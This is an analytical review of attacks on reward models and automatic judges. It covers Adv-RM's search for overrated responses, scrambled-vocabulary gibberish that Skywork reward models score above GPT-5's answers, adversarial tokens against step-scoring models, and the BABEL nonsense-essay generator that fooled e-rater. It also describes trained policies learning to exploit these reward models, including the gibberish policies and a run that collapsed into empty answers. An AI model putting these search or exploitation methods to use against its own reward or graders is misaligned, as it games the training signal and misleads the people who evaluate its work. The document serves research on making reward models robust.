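Zhao and colleagues knew which empty answers to test because one of their training runs had collapsed into writing them. Developers of a new reward model usually don't know which bad text to test. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, therefore built Adv-RM, which automatically searches for bad text that a given reward model scores highly. In 2025 they ran it on three of the highest-ranked reward models and found a different weakness in each.

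### Searching with a second reward model

If a policy learns only to raise the target's score, it will often do so by writing good answers, so the search needs some sign that a response is bad. Asking people would be too slow, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. Write r₁ for the score from the target and r₂ for the score from the second model, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy learns to write responses y to a prompt x that maximise

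r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), subject to r₁(x, y) > T(x).

T(x) is the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to the prompt from the policy's starting model. The group tried 8, 10 and 12 for the weight λ. A response that misses the threshold gets a large fixed deduction instead.

Suppose λ is 10 and T(x) is 0. One response scores 3 with the target model and 1 with the second model, and another scores 1 and −1. The models differ by two points on each response, but both give the first a positive score, so it is probably a good answer. The formula gives it 3 − 10 = −7 and gives the other response 1 + 10 = 11. Without the threshold, a response that scored −2 with both models would get −2 + 20 = 18, more than either of these, and the policy would learn to write text that both models score low.

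After training, the group keeps only the responses that clear the threshold and have a formula value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

They ran a synthetic experiment like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton to see what each part of the method contributes. The gold reward model, Llama-Nemotron-70B, labelled training pairs for two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data. A response counted as a success if its target score was above average and its gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 73% without the final filter, 16% without the extra weight on the second model, and 0% without the threshold.

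### What each model overrated

The three targets were Llama-Nemotron-70B itself, Skywork-Gemma-27B and Nemotron-340B. In October 2024 they scored 94.1, 93.8 and 92.0 on RewardBench (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024). Newer models have since overtaken them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports RewardBench 2 scores of 75.8 for Skywork-Gemma-27B and 84.1 for the 2025 successor that Zhang and colleagues later fooled with gibberish.

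Skywork-Gemma-27B gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron-70B to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-340B to responses without punctuation. Missing punctuation is the mildest of these faults, since a reader can often still work out the answer. Bukharin and colleagues give examples of these faults but don't count how many of the successful responses have them.

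The models were trained on different kinds of data. Skywork-Gemma-27B, built on Google's Gemma 2, was trained on 80,000 preference pairs (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). Nemotron-340B was trained on about 10,000 examples to predict human grades (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). It was still vulnerable to attack, so the problem isn't limited to models trained on comparisons. A loss based on grades has no term for text that nobody graded, much as the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for response C.

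Llama-Nemotron-70B learned from both grades and comparisons. Its labellers could mark a pair "Neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad to compare meaningfully, and Wang and colleagues excluded those marks from the training data. That was reasonable, because comparing two worthless responses doesn't show that either is worse than a good one. But it also meant that the reward model learned nothing from the labellers' rejections of worthless text.

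### Success rates by judge

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed. An attack succeeds if the target scores the bad response above another answer to the same prompt but the judge prefers the other answer. TextFooler is an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. "Overoptimisation" means ordinary training on the target's score, continued for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy.

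| Target | Source of responses | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| | Overoptimisation | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| | TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| | Overoptimisation | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| | TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron-340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| | Overoptimisation | 18 | 23 | 19 |
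| | TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |

Four people judged 50 samples from each method without knowing which method had produced them. With so few samples, the human figures of 83% and 79% have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, so they don't show that either Nemotron model was more robust.

Llama 405B gave an oddly low success rate of 24% for attacks on Llama-Nemotron-70B, while DeepSeek-R1 gave 71%. Both LLM judges saw each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. This rule would lower the success rate if a judge was undecided or tended to pick whichever answer came first, but DeepSeek-R1 followed the same rule. Llama 405B wasn't lenient towards all bad text either, since it gave 99% and 82% for the other two targets.

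More likely, Llama 405B overlooks damage to one part of an otherwise sound answer. TextFooler also leaves most of an answer intact, and its success rate was only 1% or 2% when judged by Llama 405B, compared with 13% to 20% when judged by people. Another possibility is that Llama models miss the same flaws, because Llama-Nemotron-70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and the judge is a larger Llama 3 model. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Either way, the human figure is the better guide, and Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial text may fool an LLM judge too.

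### Weak transfer between models

If all reward models overrated the same feature of text, a response that one model overrated should also get high scores from the others. The group tested this by taking the responses found for each target model and scoring them with the other models. They saw some weak transfer involving Skywork-Gemma-27B and none between the two Nemotron models.

The search itself partly explains this result. Llama-Nemotron-70B was the second reward model in the searches against Skywork-Gemma-27B and Nemotron-340B, so each point it gave a response lowered the policy's reward by about ten. Responses found that way were very unlikely to score well with it. The search against Llama-Nemotron-70B is more informative because its second model was an unnamed in-house model, not Nemotron-340B, and Nemotron-340B still didn't score the resulting gibberish highly. Adv-RM also can't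 discover a weakness that its two reward models share, because the formula gives a low value to text they both overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw similar differences among their reward models without searching for bad text. When they used one model to pick the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run also overrated the chosen responses, but models from other pretraining runs scored them much lower.

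Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also argue that a reward model's failures depend on the particular model. They used the reward model's own scores to steer a language model, token by token, towards responses that the reward model would score wrongly. This worked much better than generic edits for finding good responses that were scored too low. But random edits and prompts based on known biases did about as well at finding bad responses that were scored too high, so some overrated text is easy to find without knowing anything about the particular reward model.

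Some biases also carry over from one model to another. *SteerRM* (2026) describes internal features that respond to formatting in a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the same features in five other reward models made all five more accurate on hard test pairs, with gains of 14.2% for one and 28.4% for another. The features were common across the Llama 3.1 8B family, whereas the three reward models that Bukharin and colleagues targeted each had a different base model.

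Weak transfer is therefore evidence against the idea that a single kind of bad text, or a single bias such as length, produces undeserved high scores in every reward model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the models share a shortage of training examples. If the training comparisons don't determine how nonsense is scored, and pretraining does instead, each model could easily overrate different nonsense.

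### How often ordinary training got there

Ordinary training rarely produced anything as bad. In the synthetic experiment, overoptimised policies succeeded against the target on about 8% of prompts, and on only 1% to 3% if success also required a very low gold score. The group found that these policies often wrote high-quality responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM succeeded on at least 99% of prompts by the looser standard, but it had four attempts at each, and the group kept the one with the largest gap between the two reward models' scores.

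Human raters found a higher success rate for overoptimisation on the three leading models, at 18% to 24%. But an answer counts as a success under this measure if it is worse than another that the reward model scored lower, so ordinary ranking mistakes count too. Synonym swaps succeeded at nearly the same rate.

The difference between 8% and 99% is unsurprising, since Adv-RM rewards the policy for low scores from the second model, which pushes it towards bad text. Ordinary training rewards the policy only for high scores from the target model, and good writing is often the easiest way to get them. Adv-RM's success rates are good evidence that overrated text exists and that a search can find it, but they greatly overstate how much of it normal training would produce.

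The 8% figure may be somewhat too low. The gold model in that experiment, Llama-Nemotron-70B, overrates gibberish in the middle of long text, so it could have failed to penalise it. The overoptimised policies also trained for only 150 steps in the synthetic experiment and 240 on real data, while the policy that learned to answer with a single brace took about 450 steps to do so. Longer runs might therefore have produced worse text, though the comparison is loose because that policy trained on an LLM judge's verdicts.

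### When disagreement predicts quality

Adv-RM relies on the assumption that a response is probably bad when two reward models disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with the two 8-billion-parameter models from the synthetic experiment. Among ordinary answers, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). Among responses that Adv-RM found, the correlation was −0.70, so more disagreement usually meant lower quality. The target's scores were similar in both sets, so they don't explain the difference.

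The same relation between disagreement and quality could produce both figures. Suppose quality falls by one point for every point of disagreement, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If disagreement has a standard deviation of only 0.05, as it might among ordinary answers, the random variation hides its effect almost completely, and its correlation with quality is −0.05. If disagreement's standard deviation is 1, the correlation is −0.71.

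This supports using disagreement to search for bad text, where only large values matter. It offers less support for the common safeguard of subtracting a disagreement penalty during ordinary training, which Bukharin and colleagues expect to add some noise while the responses remain ordinary. There is some doubt about the −0.70 correlation, because the paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for r₁ − λ · r₂. If the test used the weighted version, much of the correlation might just reflect low scores from the second model.

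*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty with ensembles, which measure how much a group of models disagree. The size of the reward model and the model it started from affected the results most. Earlier projects mostly used one method without comparing it with others, and many started from a general-purpose language model when one already tuned for scoring would have been better.

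### Retraining on the bad text

The search also produces training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad response they had found with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one that the target had scored above average. They labelled the ordinary answer as better without asking a human. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. In a second round, they searched for the new model's weaknesses and added those too. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

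They did this with 8-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama 3.1, not the three leading ones. Their real preference data came from Wang and colleagues' training set of 6,766 pairs, and the extra pairs equaled about 15% of that number.

Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on the standard one. In the synthetic experiment, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell much less after the peak. RRM, a rival method that takes its extra training responses from answers to other prompts, also did well, but training was less stable than with Adv-RM. The whole Adv-RM procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

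The retrained reward model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.3 for the standard one. It scored slightly lower on easy conversations and safety, and higher on hard conversations and reasoning. The retrained model could withstand much more training, but these scores would have given a developer little reason to choose it.

Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the pairs because they are too alike. This is plausible, since once a policy finds a trick that scores well, training tends to reinforce that trick rather than produce new ones. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues repaired an LLM judge by adding 20,000 truncated answers to its training data, with little apparent harm.

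In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM against faults that leave the text readable. They measured how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. The rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training on a standard reward model and 47.6% after training on one repaired with Adv-RM. The repair also reduced the average length of summaries from 341 tokens to 198, though the starting model had averaged 142. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining problems to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data. When they retrained the reward model on examples from their own search, which doesn't depend on a second reward model, the rate of giving up correct answers fell to 43.1%.

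The search's failure after two rounds shows only that the new reward model resists that search. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out that Bukharin and colleagues didn't try standard attacks on their retrained models. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models and search-engine rankers against typos, token swaps or inserted sentences, and found that protection against one kind of attack often didn't extend to another. Models could also look more robust than they were when the attacker had only a few attempts, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of edits to each text. Training against several kinds of attack at once gave strong protection, in some cases better than training against only the attack used in the test.

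## Gibberish scored above GPT-5's answers

Adv-RM needed a second reward model because a policy can raise the target reward model's score by writing good answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by scrambling all of the policy's output before the reward model scored it, which made a good answer practically impossible. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, but scored the gibberish above GPT-5's answers nearly every time.

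### Scrambling the vocabulary

A language model outputs a series of numbers, one for each token, and its tokenizer maps each number to a piece of text. In ordinary training, software turns the policy's numbers into text and then turns that text into the reward model's numbers. Zhang's group replaced both steps with a fixed rule that swaps each of the policy's numbers for one of the reward model's.

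Suppose the policy writes "The dog ran", and its tokenizer numbers those words 12, 800 and 45. In the reward model's vocabulary, the same numbers might belong to a Turkish suffix, a piece of program code and a Chinese adverb, so the reward model scores those three fragments instead. Any fluent story becomes gibberish in this way, but each number always maps to the same fragment, so the policy can still learn which of its words lead to higher scores.

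The group tried two rules. In the first, the policy and the reward model came from different families, and the Qwen-based reward model received the Llama policy's token numbers unchanged. In the second, the two models shared a vocabulary, which the group shuffled at random before training.

The policy then learned by reinforcement learning from the scores alone, with no KL penalty. Unlike the gradient search that Christian and colleagues used, this method doesn't need access to the reward model's weights. An ordinary policy starts its search from readable sentences because it already writes them, but with a scrambled vocabulary the same writing habits produce text far from normal language, and the search starts there.

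Training lasted 1,500 steps. The scrambled text's average score started at about −17 with the Llama-based reward model and −15 with a Qwen-based one. With the Llama-based model, the average rose slowly for about 500 steps, then climbed quickly past GPT-5's.

### The scores

After training, Zhang and colleagues compared eight responses to each of 100 prompts with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They did this for the Llama-based model and for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which ranked sixth on RewardBench 2.

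| Text | Llama-based: average score | Llama-based: beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based: average score | Qwen-based: beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, numbers unchanged | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, vocabulary shuffled | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

With the numbers unchanged, the winning text for the Llama-based model consisted mostly of reserved special tokens (vocabulary entries set aside for control purposes) mixed with short broken strings. For the Qwen-based model, it repeated Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and pieces of code such as "assertNotNull". The text was highly repetitive in both cases, evidently because the policy had learned a few patterns that scored well and used them regardless of the prompt.

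In one example, the prompt asked for a five-sentence story. The Llama-based model gave the gibberish 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes training these reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, so the gap between two scores can be read as odds:

odds = e^(43.75 − 30.63) = e^13.12 ≈ 500,000.

Taken literally, the reward model's scores predict that a labeller would choose the gibberish 500,000 times for every time they chose the story. If this pair had been in the training data, with the story labelled as better, its loss would have been 13.1, compared with 0.69 if the model had scored both responses the same. Training would have strongly corrected such an error, so the data probably contained few or no pairs like this one.

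The Qwen-based model made a less extreme mistake on a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. It scored the gibberish 15.56 and GPT-5's story 14.38, which means odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of the gibberish.

Its failures were also concentrated on a few prompts. With the shuffled vocabulary, 57 of the 800 responses scored no higher than GPT-5's answer, and 48 of those came from six prompts on which all eight attempts failed. Those attempts may have failed because GPT-5's answers to the six prompts scored unusually high. For instance, GPT-5's five-sentence story scored 13 points above its average on the Llama-based model. Part of that difference could come from the prompt rather than the quality of the story, as with any Bradley–Terry model.

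### Random tokens score low

The reward model can distinguish some nonsense from real answers. The Llama-based model scored random sequences of 2,048 tokens an average of 20.9 points below GPT-5's answers, which corresponds to odds of about a billion to one in GPT-5's favour, and none scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

The few wins on the Qwen-based model also did not come from generally high scores for random text. The 1.0% rate is eight responses out of 800, which could be the eight responses to a single prompt whose GPT-5 answer scored low.

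High-scoring gibberish must therefore be rare. If more than about 0.4% of random sequences could beat GPT-5, 800 draws would probably have included one. But the number of possible 2,048-token sequences has more than 10,000 digits, so even a tiny share of them is an enormous number. A search that moves towards higher scores can find high-scoring gibberish, even though random sampling practically never would.

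A random sequence of that length contains only about 15 repeated tokens, whereas the winning gibberish repeated itself constantly, so the control doesn't rule out that repetitive nonsense might score higher in general. Other results from the same experiment make this unlikely. The scrambled sentences from the start of training kept the ordinary repetitions of language but scored around −17, lower than random tokens. Shortened versions of the winning strings also scored low.

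Christian and colleagues found a bias toward common words, which would tend to lower the scores of random sequences because most of a vocabulary consists of uncommon fragments. In eight of their ten reward models, more common words scored higher as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. In five, this remained true after they allowed for common words being more positive. Their own search produced strings that were often ungrammatical but included recognisable words such as "Love" and "beautiful". The scrambled vocabulary led to text that lacked even that connection to the prompt.

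The same contrast between random and searched text appears in reward models that score reasoning steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions to competition mathematics problems. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, random tokens left scores low, while 100 searched tokens raised the average from 0.24 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same tokens raised scores from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems from the following year's competition. The effect survived small changes to the tokens, so the high scores covered a fairly wide range of similar strings.

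The search worked poorly on two larger models. Tiwari and colleagues raised the score from 0.29 to 0.35 at best on the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model, and on a Qwen model of the same size the search lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. They attribute the Qwen result to the model's scoring rule, which takes the lowest step score in a solution, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another falls. That is plausible, but they also put the tokens before the solution instead of after it, which makes the models hard to compare.

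The Qwen model resisted tokens found by search, but a policy trained on its scores still learned to avoid mistakes by writing minimal text with little substance. The high-scoring strings in this study were closer to language than the gibberish from the scrambled vocabulary. They typically consisted of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

### A jump in the last 256 tokens

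Longer answers often score higher, and the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers was 2,048 tokens long, the most the policy could write. To see whether length explained the scores, Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at every 256 tokens and scored the shortened versions. Both reward models gave low or negative scores to versions under 1,024 tokens. On the Llama-based model, the score was only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's average of +17.48, but jumped to more than +30 at 2,048 tokens.

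Most of the increase in score came in the last eighth of the response. A simple preference for length would have produced most of it before then.

Shorter versions scored badly because the policy earned reward for complete responses, so nothing encouraged it to write 1,792 tokens that would score well by themselves. It is less clear what happens inside the reward model over the final 256 tokens. Zhang's group describe a failure that depends on length, in which certain patterns need enough room to produce an extreme score. But cutting text from the end removes the ending as well as reducing the length, and the ending may matter more. Cutting 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help separate the two effects. If the score stayed above 30, the ending would be the better explanation.

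### Why these strings? Some conjectures

One possible cause is tokens that rarely appear in the underlying language model's training data, which can happen because developers usually build the tokenizer's list from a separate, smaller collection of text. Land and Bartolo (2024) devised a way to find these tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp*. In models that use separate vectors for input and output tokens, the input vector of an unseen token stays small, so they selected the tokens with the smallest input vectors as candidates. They then tested each candidate with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%, as it did for 556 of the 2,540 candidates in Llama 3 8B.

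Neither pretraining nor preference data includes long runs of under-trained tokens, so the network's response to them is largely unconstrained. This is consistent with the reserved special tokens in the gibberish that the Llama-based reward model scored highly. One of the responses that Zhang and colleagues print also contains the Cyrillic fragment "итися", which Land and Bartolo list as under-trained in Llama 3 70B.

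A single shared fragment is weak evidence for this explanation, and other facts count against it. A random sequence of 2,048 tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary would contain about nine of the 556 under-trained tokens, so having a few isn't enough to produce a high score. The strings that beat the Qwen-based model also contained many ordinary words from other languages. Rare tokens may make the search easier on some reward models without being necessary.

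Alternatively, the policy may have exploited the fact that the score depends only on the last token's vector. It might have learned an ending that produces a high-scoring vector almost regardless of what comes before, which would explain the sudden jump. If the response also hit the length limit without an end marker, the linear head would be scoring a kind of vector that was absent from its training. But a missing end marker can't explain the high scores by itself, because random sequences of the same length scored low.

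The linear head may also be extrapolating. During training it learns a direction in which vectors move as responses improve, and the score keeps rising when a vector lies further in that direction than any training example. *CoRe* (2026) reports this pattern in a reward model for generated video. After the video generator was trained against a fixed reward model, its clips formed a group almost completely separate from the real ones. They lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real clips, where the reward model had no training examples, and received uniformly high scores. The same measurement could show whether the Skywork models' vectors for gibberish lie in a similar region, which is still an open question.

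### What first place on RewardBench 2 measures

The simplest explanation for a top-ranked reward model failing this badly is that the ranking doesn't test models on gibberish. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, and earns credit if the right one scores highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time on these prompts.

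The benchmark has six parts, each testing a different ability:

- Factuality uses wrong responses with factual errors, some of them deliberately subtle.
- Precise instruction following adds a condition such as "Answer without the letter u", which only the right response meets.
- Math covers problems from school to university level.
- Safety tests whether the reward model prefers suitable handling of requests related to harm.
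- Focus uses wrong responses that answer a slightly different request.
- Ties asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer.

The Llama-based Skywork model averaged 84.1, with scores ranging from 66.3 on precise instructions to 98.4 on focus. These distinctions are difficult, and the model's rank is deserved. But the responses came from 20 language models or from people, so the wrong ones were mostly fluent attempts at an answer. A reward model could score a particular string of gibberish above every response in the benchmark and still average 84.1, because the benchmark doesn't include that string.

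Malik and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on standard tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. That is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts usefulness for choosing among answers, but the 16 candidates were ordinary text from an ordinary language model.

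The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less accurately. Malik's group trained policies on 17 reward models. When the reward model and policy came from the same model family, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did poorly when they came from a different family than the policy. The group concludes that accuracy is necessary for this kind of training but "not sufficient".

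Wrong answers in the benchmark can also be edited until a reward model scores them above the right ones. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters and took 100 RewardBench 2 prompts on which it scored the right answer highest. They then edited the wrong answers, keeping the edits that raised the score. Simple changes such as typos and repeated words eventually lifted 93.3% of the wrong answers above the right one. Replacing words with others that a language model rated as plausible did so for 99.3%, after an average of about 49 rounds of edits. Ranking the original answers correctly is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will correctly rank versions found by this kind of search.

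The data behind the Skywork models has a similar limitation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes 26 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, about 400 times as many pairs as OpenAI's summarisation project collected. The developers looked for weaknesses by finding pairs that the current model ranked wrongly, then retrieving and relabelling similar ones. This procedure can't retrieve a kind of text that none of the sources contains.

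### Defences and related tests since April 2026

The attack first appeared in April 2026, and later work mostly concerns readable text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests the same Llama-based Skywork model on response pairs it ranks correctly. Rewriting the responses without changing their meaning reversed some of those rankings, so the model also has weaknesses much closer to normal language.

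*HARVE* (2026) proposes a repair that edits only the linear head, as BiasReducer does. It uses pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to estimate which directions to remove. These pairs could in principle include gibberish, but the paper's benchmark of 1,203 pairs covers false authority, broken reasoning, flattery, answers to the wrong question and polished writing that hides mistakes. A good result on this benchmark doesn't show that the repaired model would reject a page of code fragments.

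Penalising unfamiliar responses looks better suited to this problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this when choosing the best of several answers. In one case, the reward model placed a long but wrong mathematical answer in the top 0.2% of responses, and the method lowered its score because it was unlike the training data. Gibberish should be far easier to recognise as unfamiliar. But a policy trained against both the reward model and the penalty might find text that scores high and passes as familiar.

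An ordinary KL penalty also discourages this gibberish. At β = 0.05, the earlier estimate of 25 points for 50 tokens of gibberish becomes about 1,000 points for 2,048 tokens, far more than the average gain of 26 points over GPT-5's answers. If repetition made nine tenths of the tokens so predictable that they added almost nothing to the penalty, it would fall to about 100 points, or to about 20 at β = 0.01, which is less than the gain. Even then, a policy that starts from readable text would have to generate something close to the high-scoring string before training could reinforce it.

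## High-flown nonsense rated as good writing

Zhang and colleagues needed 1,500 training steps to find gibberish that their reward models scored highly. A person can write other kinds of nonsense without such a search by guessing what a judge will score highly. Nonsense with showy vocabulary has earned high scores from programs that grade exam essays and from OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

### Essay graders and the BABEL generator

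Automatic essay grading dates from the 1960s. Ellis Page, who pioneered it, separated the quality an examiner cares about from a measurable stand-in for it. A computer couldn't tell whether a student chose words aptly, but it could count how many were missing from a list of common words. Decades later, the test maker Educational Testing Service (ETS) still followed this approach in its grader, e-rater, which calculates a set of features f for each essay and adds them up:

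score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.

ETS chooses the weights w that best reproduce human raters' scores on a large collection of student essays. E-rater therefore resembles a simple scalar reward model whose features were designed by people instead of learned by a network. In 2014 the features measured errors of grammar, usage and mechanics, the number and length of the essay's sections, sentence variety, common word combinations, vocabulary rarity and average word length, but not whether the essay made sense.

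In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates exploited this by building the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which took them four weeks. As Perelman (2020) describes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, the program turns one to three keywords into about 500 words of nonsense full of long, rare words. One of its essays includes the line "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". The team designed it mainly around ETS's published description of e-rater, but its essays scored well on all four computer graders they could get access to. Education Week (2014) reported that one essay scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile. A demonstration in 2012 had shown that computer graders agreed reasonably well with human graders, but it used essays written by students.

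Perelman tested e-rater through a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to graduate schools. He submitted 19 pairs of essays, and the scores for a pair ranged from two 4s to two 6s, the maximum. Of the 38 essays, 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those were 950 to 999 words long because Perelman had shuffled together the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords. All 38 essays had the same kind of vocabulary, so length probably helped to separate the 6s from the rest, and the shuffling evidently did little harm to the scores.

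The contribution of the rare words is less clear. ETS researchers had replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. BABEL uses far more rare words than that, but its essays also differ from students' essays in many other ways, so neither test shows how much heavy use of rare words affects the score.

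### A detector made from the grader's own features

The test maker's response came from Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five exam tasks, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version with new features for coherence, grammar and the use of source material gave mostly 3s and 4s to the essays for the graduate-school test, but it still gave a 5 to about three quarters of those for a teacher-training test.

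On a fifth task, which asks examinees to compare two sources, both versions gave nearly all the BABEL essays a 5. This was the only task for which e-rater used the new source-material feature, and the scores didn't change.

To see why the scores were so high, Cahill and colleagues compared the features of BABEL essays with those of student essays that had similar scores. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. For vocabulary, it was 1.00 on all five tasks, so BABEL's word choice was outside the range of the student essays. For mechanics, such as spelling, it was only 0.21 to 0.37. The researchers suggest that e-rater overrates BABEL essays because it uses each feature's value without considering whether that value is normal.

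Suppose a grader learns from student essays whose words average four to five letters, and it gives half a point for each letter above four. Within that range, word length is worth at most half a point. An essay whose words average seven letters gets 1.5 points, although the training data contained no evidence that such prose is good. A linear formula keeps adding points at the same rate even when a feature is far outside the range seen in training. The linear head of a scalar reward model may extrapolate in the same way.

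E-rater's features did contain enough information to reject the BABEL essays. Cahill and colleagues used them to train a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to separate BABEL essays from student essays. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. A decision tree can learn that rare words are a bad sign beyond a certain point, which a linear model can't.

The detector also raised few false alarms. It flagged 90 of 434,656 student essays, and human raters had already given all but one of those the lowest score or marked them unscorable. (The paper's abstract gives the number as 76, the count for the source-comparison task alone.) In a high-stakes exam, a flagged essay goes to another human rater. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) later patented the method.

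Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL during an exam. Students can, however, memorise rare words and pad their essays. He pointed to an earlier ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested this might be because coaching schools taught students to memorise long passages, which human raters marked down as off topic. If so, e-rater was overrating fluent, irrelevant text in real exams. The GRE limited the damage by having a person score every essay too, and a second person if the first person's score was far from e-rater's.

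Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL, and that essays with only some nonsense in them may be harder to detect. They therefore also tested a more general measure, based on how closely an essay's words are related. It represents each word as a vector u and averages

cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) = (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

over all pairs of words, leaving out very common ones. On opinion essays from an English test, BABEL averaged 0.093 and students 0.132, with almost no overlap. On the source-comparison task, the students averaged only 0.103, and many of their essays fell in BABEL's range. The measure would also miss an essay that strings together closely related words without making any point.

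### A wet street and a "cryptographic hash"

E-rater had no feature for meaning, so its failure is weak evidence about judges that can follow a text. A modern language model can explain what a paragraph means and often point out where it makes no sense. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models still gave high marks to elaborate nonsense. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes his experiments, which covered models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, released in 2026.

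Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. One of the most extreme versions no longer mentions the man, the street or the rain. It begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and goes on to describe photons that whisper prayers.

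The models rated this version highly, and Heilig says they consistently rated nonsense above plainer text. Switching on their reasoning, so that they worked through the problem before answering, didn't remove the effect. He repeated the tests many times, but The Star doesn't report the number of trials or the average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Giving nonsense a high mark for literary quality is a less obvious mistake than accepting a colon as the answer to a sum, because some admired poems are obscure and the models were not rating clarity. Another of Heilig's tests is better evidence of a fault. When he added nonsense to an argument and asked the model to evaluate the argument, the rating sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A lower rating might be a reasonable penalty for the nonsense, but there is no good reason for meaningless words to make an argument more convincing.

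Rare vocabulary may not be the only cause. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) compared language models' ratings of texts before and after making them worse in one respect at a time. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered ratings by 0.41 points on average, compared with 2.3 for damaging the author's voice and 2.8 for damaging the structure. If the models mainly rewarded unusual words, replacing those words should have lowered ratings more. But removing rare words from a finished piece is different from adding many to a plain one, and a three-sentence text has little structure to lose. Heilig's versions also introduced new images and broke up the grammar, so the models may have taken the text for experimental poetry.

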